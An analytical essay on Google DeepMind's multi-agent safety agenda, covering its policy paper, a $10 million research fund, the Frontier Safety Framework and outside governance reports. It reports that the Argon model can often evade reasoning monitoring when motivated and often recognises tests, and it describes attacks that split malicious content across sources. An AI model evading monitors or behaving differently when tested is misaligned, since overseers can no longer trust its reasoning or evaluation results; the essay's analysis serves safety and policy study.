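Reviewing an agent's reasoning also works only while the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on its new leading model, Zvi concludes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade this kind of monitoring when it has a motive. Evading it makes the model worse at hard tasks, which provides some protection for now.

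### Open questions about groups of agents

When the paper turns to several agents, according to the blog post, the wording changes to "could" and "may", and research ideas replace instructions. The paper takes up the hypothesis that general ability could appear first in a network of agents, and warns that safeguards for single agents may then fail entirely. It also describes three "systemic traps", in which the harm comes from how agents interact and not from a flaw in any one of them:

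- Many agents compete for the same resource and overload it. If a storm cancelled hundreds of flights, for instance, thousands of travel agents might search the same hotel's website at once and make it unusable for everyone.
- A false signal grows as agents react to each other. The paper compares this to the flash crash of 2010.
- Pieces of malicious content sit in different sources, where each looks harmless, until an agent combines them.

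According to the blog post, the solutions are likely to come from circuit breakers and market rules, not firewalls. This is plausible for the false signal, but the hotel could protect its website by limiting how many requests it accepts, without any change to the market. A check on the agent that combines the malicious pieces might also catch the attack, so one organisation can still intervene in some of these problems.

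Responsibility is harder to assign. Each agent in a long chain carries out its part without questioning the whole task, which the paper calls a "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues had warned of the same behavior in their work on delegation. The blog's author considers this an immediate problem because current software already passes tasks between agents without recording why, or what would count as success. Developers could start recording both now. The author thinks reputation systems can wait, since agents that trade with each other for years don't exist yet. The many fake ratings on public blockchains also support waiting.

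Tentative wording is reasonable where nobody knows the answer, but it places few demands on anyone, including Google. A company that doesn't know how to prevent a cascade can still promise to test for one before releasing an agent. Shah and Flynn make no such promise for interacting agents. They write that Google intends to build on its frameworks so that it can deploy capable AI with confidence.

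### Support for defenders

According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, the recommendations for the wider ecosystem range from cyber defence to societal resilience. Google took a step in this direction in September by initially releasing Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google wanted to keep the model away from hackers. Google also said that early testers had found a flaw, missed by other advanced models, in software used by hospitals worldwide.

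This gives defenders a head start against attackers, but it would do little about overpriced kettles or the gradual loss of human influence, which may involve no attacker and no flaw to fix.

Google DeepMind also warned of a "narrow window" for agreeing on security protocols before multi-agent systems spread around the world. If that is right, the timing of its research programme is a problem.

### Ten million dollars for research

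A week before the policy paper, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside research. The partners are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The announcement doesn't include a figure for Google's share.

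The stated reason is that millions of agents from different organisations will soon communicate, negotiate and trade with each other. Groups of agents may suddenly develop new abilities and behaviours, and researchers lack the tools to predict, measure or monitor this. The announcement adds that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. This concern about groups of agents goes well beyond the 2025 plan, whose assumption of gradual progress concerned only individual models.

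The funders want work in four areas. The first is building realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces. The second is studying how collective abilities arise and how networks of agents fail. The third is testing the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments. The fourth is developing ways to monitor large populations of deployed agents and limit the harm they cause together.

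The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. The full sum would pay for ten projects at the higher limit or about 33 at the lower one. Companies can take part as partners but can't lead a project. Applicants have to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, because the funders expect markets to address only some of these risks.

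The call excludes lobbying and research that advocates particular laws. Such restrictions are common for charitable funding in the United States. The funded research could still produce evidence that governments could use, but somebody else would have to turn a successful experiment into a rule that every agent owner must follow.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce their decisions in autumn 2026. No grants appear to have become public by December. The projects will run for one or two years, so most final results can't arrive before late 2027, and some will take until late 2028. By then, the protocols that DeepMind wants to settle early may already be in wide use.

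Google is meanwhile deploying more agents. In an MIT Technology Review article on the fund, the opening of which the Living Library republished, Will Douglas Heaven notes that Google had made agents a centrepiece of its developer conference the month before. He also reports Shah's view that a new class of risk arises when mass-market agents work without human oversight and follow instructions from other agents.

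### Thresholds for models

A research fund doesn't commit Google to holding back a product. The company's rules for dangerous abilities are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which includes thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says these levels identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards.

Google has updated its Frontier Safety Framework twice since publishing its AGI safety plan. Google DeepMind dates version 3.0 to September 2025 and version 3.1 to April 2026. Version 3.1 adds another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes this change but criticises the new governance section as thin. It also objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability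 to outsiders.

The framework's overview gives its subject as "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". This definition doesn't mention groups of agents.

Whether the definition could still cover a group depends on what counts as a model's capability. An evaluator could run hundreds of copies of one model together, much like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and count whatever they achieved as a capability of that model. The definition would cover this without a new clause, but it would not cover a network of specialist agents from several developers, because no single model has the network's capabilities.

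Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also focuses on a single model. It has sections on training, post-launch monitoring, AI control and access for trusted users. Its misuse assessment covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of those headings refers to interacting agents, although an individual test could still involve several. Google's stated reasons for restricting Argon's release also concerned a single model, mainly what a hacker could do with it.

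Testing Argon in groups would be useful even if it never interacted with another company's agents. Zvi lists Antigravity, which has a feature for coordinating teams of agents, among the places where Argon is due to be available. Google could test such teams without anyone else's consent.

The results would need careful interpretation. Zvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessor did, and that the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. A group of agents that behaves well in a simulated market might therefore behave differently in a real one. The same problem affects the test environments that the new fund is meant to pay for.

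Google made further commitments in September, when it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary steps: controls to monitor models, an internal team to oversee the controls, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Each company remains responsible for its own technology, so these steps do not fully cover harm that two companies' agents cause together.

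The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could decide there how their agents identify themselves, or whom to call when one company's agents attack another. Competition law has made such talks risky, and a lawsuit already accuses Google and three other developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord might give companies more freedom to cooperate.

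### Duties for developers, deployers and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own advice, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), in the same month as the policy paper. The advice divides responsibility among developers, deployers (organisations that offer an agent to users or put it to work), tool providers, users, and third parties such as shops and websites.

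In August, the Australian government published a report that starts from who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote it at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, with funding from Australia's industry department. They distinguish three situations:

- **Singular governance:** One organisation controls every agent, as OpenAI did in its tests.
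- **Federated governance:** Several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules, as in the markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose.
- **Open environments:** Agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. A personal agent that emails an unfamiliar hotel is in this position.

The two documents assign different duties:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Reid and colleagues |
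|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Anticipate how others will use a model, assess its risks, defend it against planted instructions and help others add safeguards | Not one of the report's three main audiences |
| **Deployers** | Use sandboxes, limit permissions, monitor behaviour and keep logs where appropriate | Work out who governs the agents, choose suitable controls and decide whether to deploy at all |
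| **Governments** | Absent from the list of responsible actors | Assess gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close |

Most of the Forum's advice is for a company that can change its own agent. The Forum suggests, for example, that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages to outsiders, because an attacker could then use it to steal the data. A hotel-booking agent needs all three. Its deployer can reduce the danger by letting it share only a name and dates, but removing any of the three would make the agent much less useful.

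The Forum recognises that several agents are harder to supervise than one because they work in parallel and influence each other, so people can't realistically review every output. It suggests that people might instead oversee whole workflows and step in only for consequential or uncertain actions. This could work inside one company, but in an open environment there may be nobody who can see the whole workflow.

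Reid and colleagues address that limit more directly. They tell deployers to recognise where their control ends, and warn that safeguards sufficient within one organisation are not sufficient for agents that interact with outsiders. Their advice includes the option of not deploying, which a company under competitive pressure might otherwise overlook.

The report is more cautious about what governments should do. It identifies the risks that no existing organisation can address, but makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to anything. It also doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, or cases where people break rules they have agreed to. A government that wanted to regulate markets of personal agents would still have to choose the rules and find a way to enforce them.

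### What Google could do without other companies

The fund's announcement states, "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone". This is true when the agents have different owners. Google can't inspect a hotel's agent, make a rival developer slow down or order two independent shops to lower their prices. Reid and colleagues reach the same conclusion for deployers, because a deployer loses some controls at each boundary between organisations.

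But Google is also helping to create the conditions it warns about. It sells personal agents, offers tools for running teams of agents and has launched protocols that agents use to communicate and make payments. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing guidance for each organisation on what that organisation directly controls. By that standard, Google has duties as a developer, a deployer and a tool provider, while a shop that rents one agent from Google has far fewer ways to reduce the risk.

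Google's scale increases its influence. If an update made Spark favour the first offer it received, as the models in Magentic Marketplace did, thousands of hotels would have a reason to adapt. A single careless customer couldn't change the market that much. Google could also correct the fault for all its users with another update, so it is in a stronger position than the scattered owners in most of the earlier examples.

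The $10 million fund is small beside the $2.9 trillion in economic value that, according to Shah and Flynn, AI agents could create by 2030 in the United States alone. It amounts to less than $4 for every million dollars of that value. The comparison is crude, because most of the value wouldn't go to Google and the company also funds its own safety research. Still, a grant programme of this size can't replace precautions in the products.

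Google could take several precautions without an agreement with competitors. Before expanding the service, it could test many copies of Spark together and test Spark against other companies' agents in a simulated market. It could say in advance which results would delay a release, and publish the results. It could also record what each agent in its own products asks another to do, and what counts as finishing the task.

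These measures would help Google find harmful behaviour among its own agents and give governments evidence about how agents act in groups. They would not stop two independent shops from keeping kettle prices high. Some would take time and might lose Google customers, particularly if competitors released similar agents sooner. That is a good argument for common rules, but a weak reason to postpone tests Google can already run by itself.
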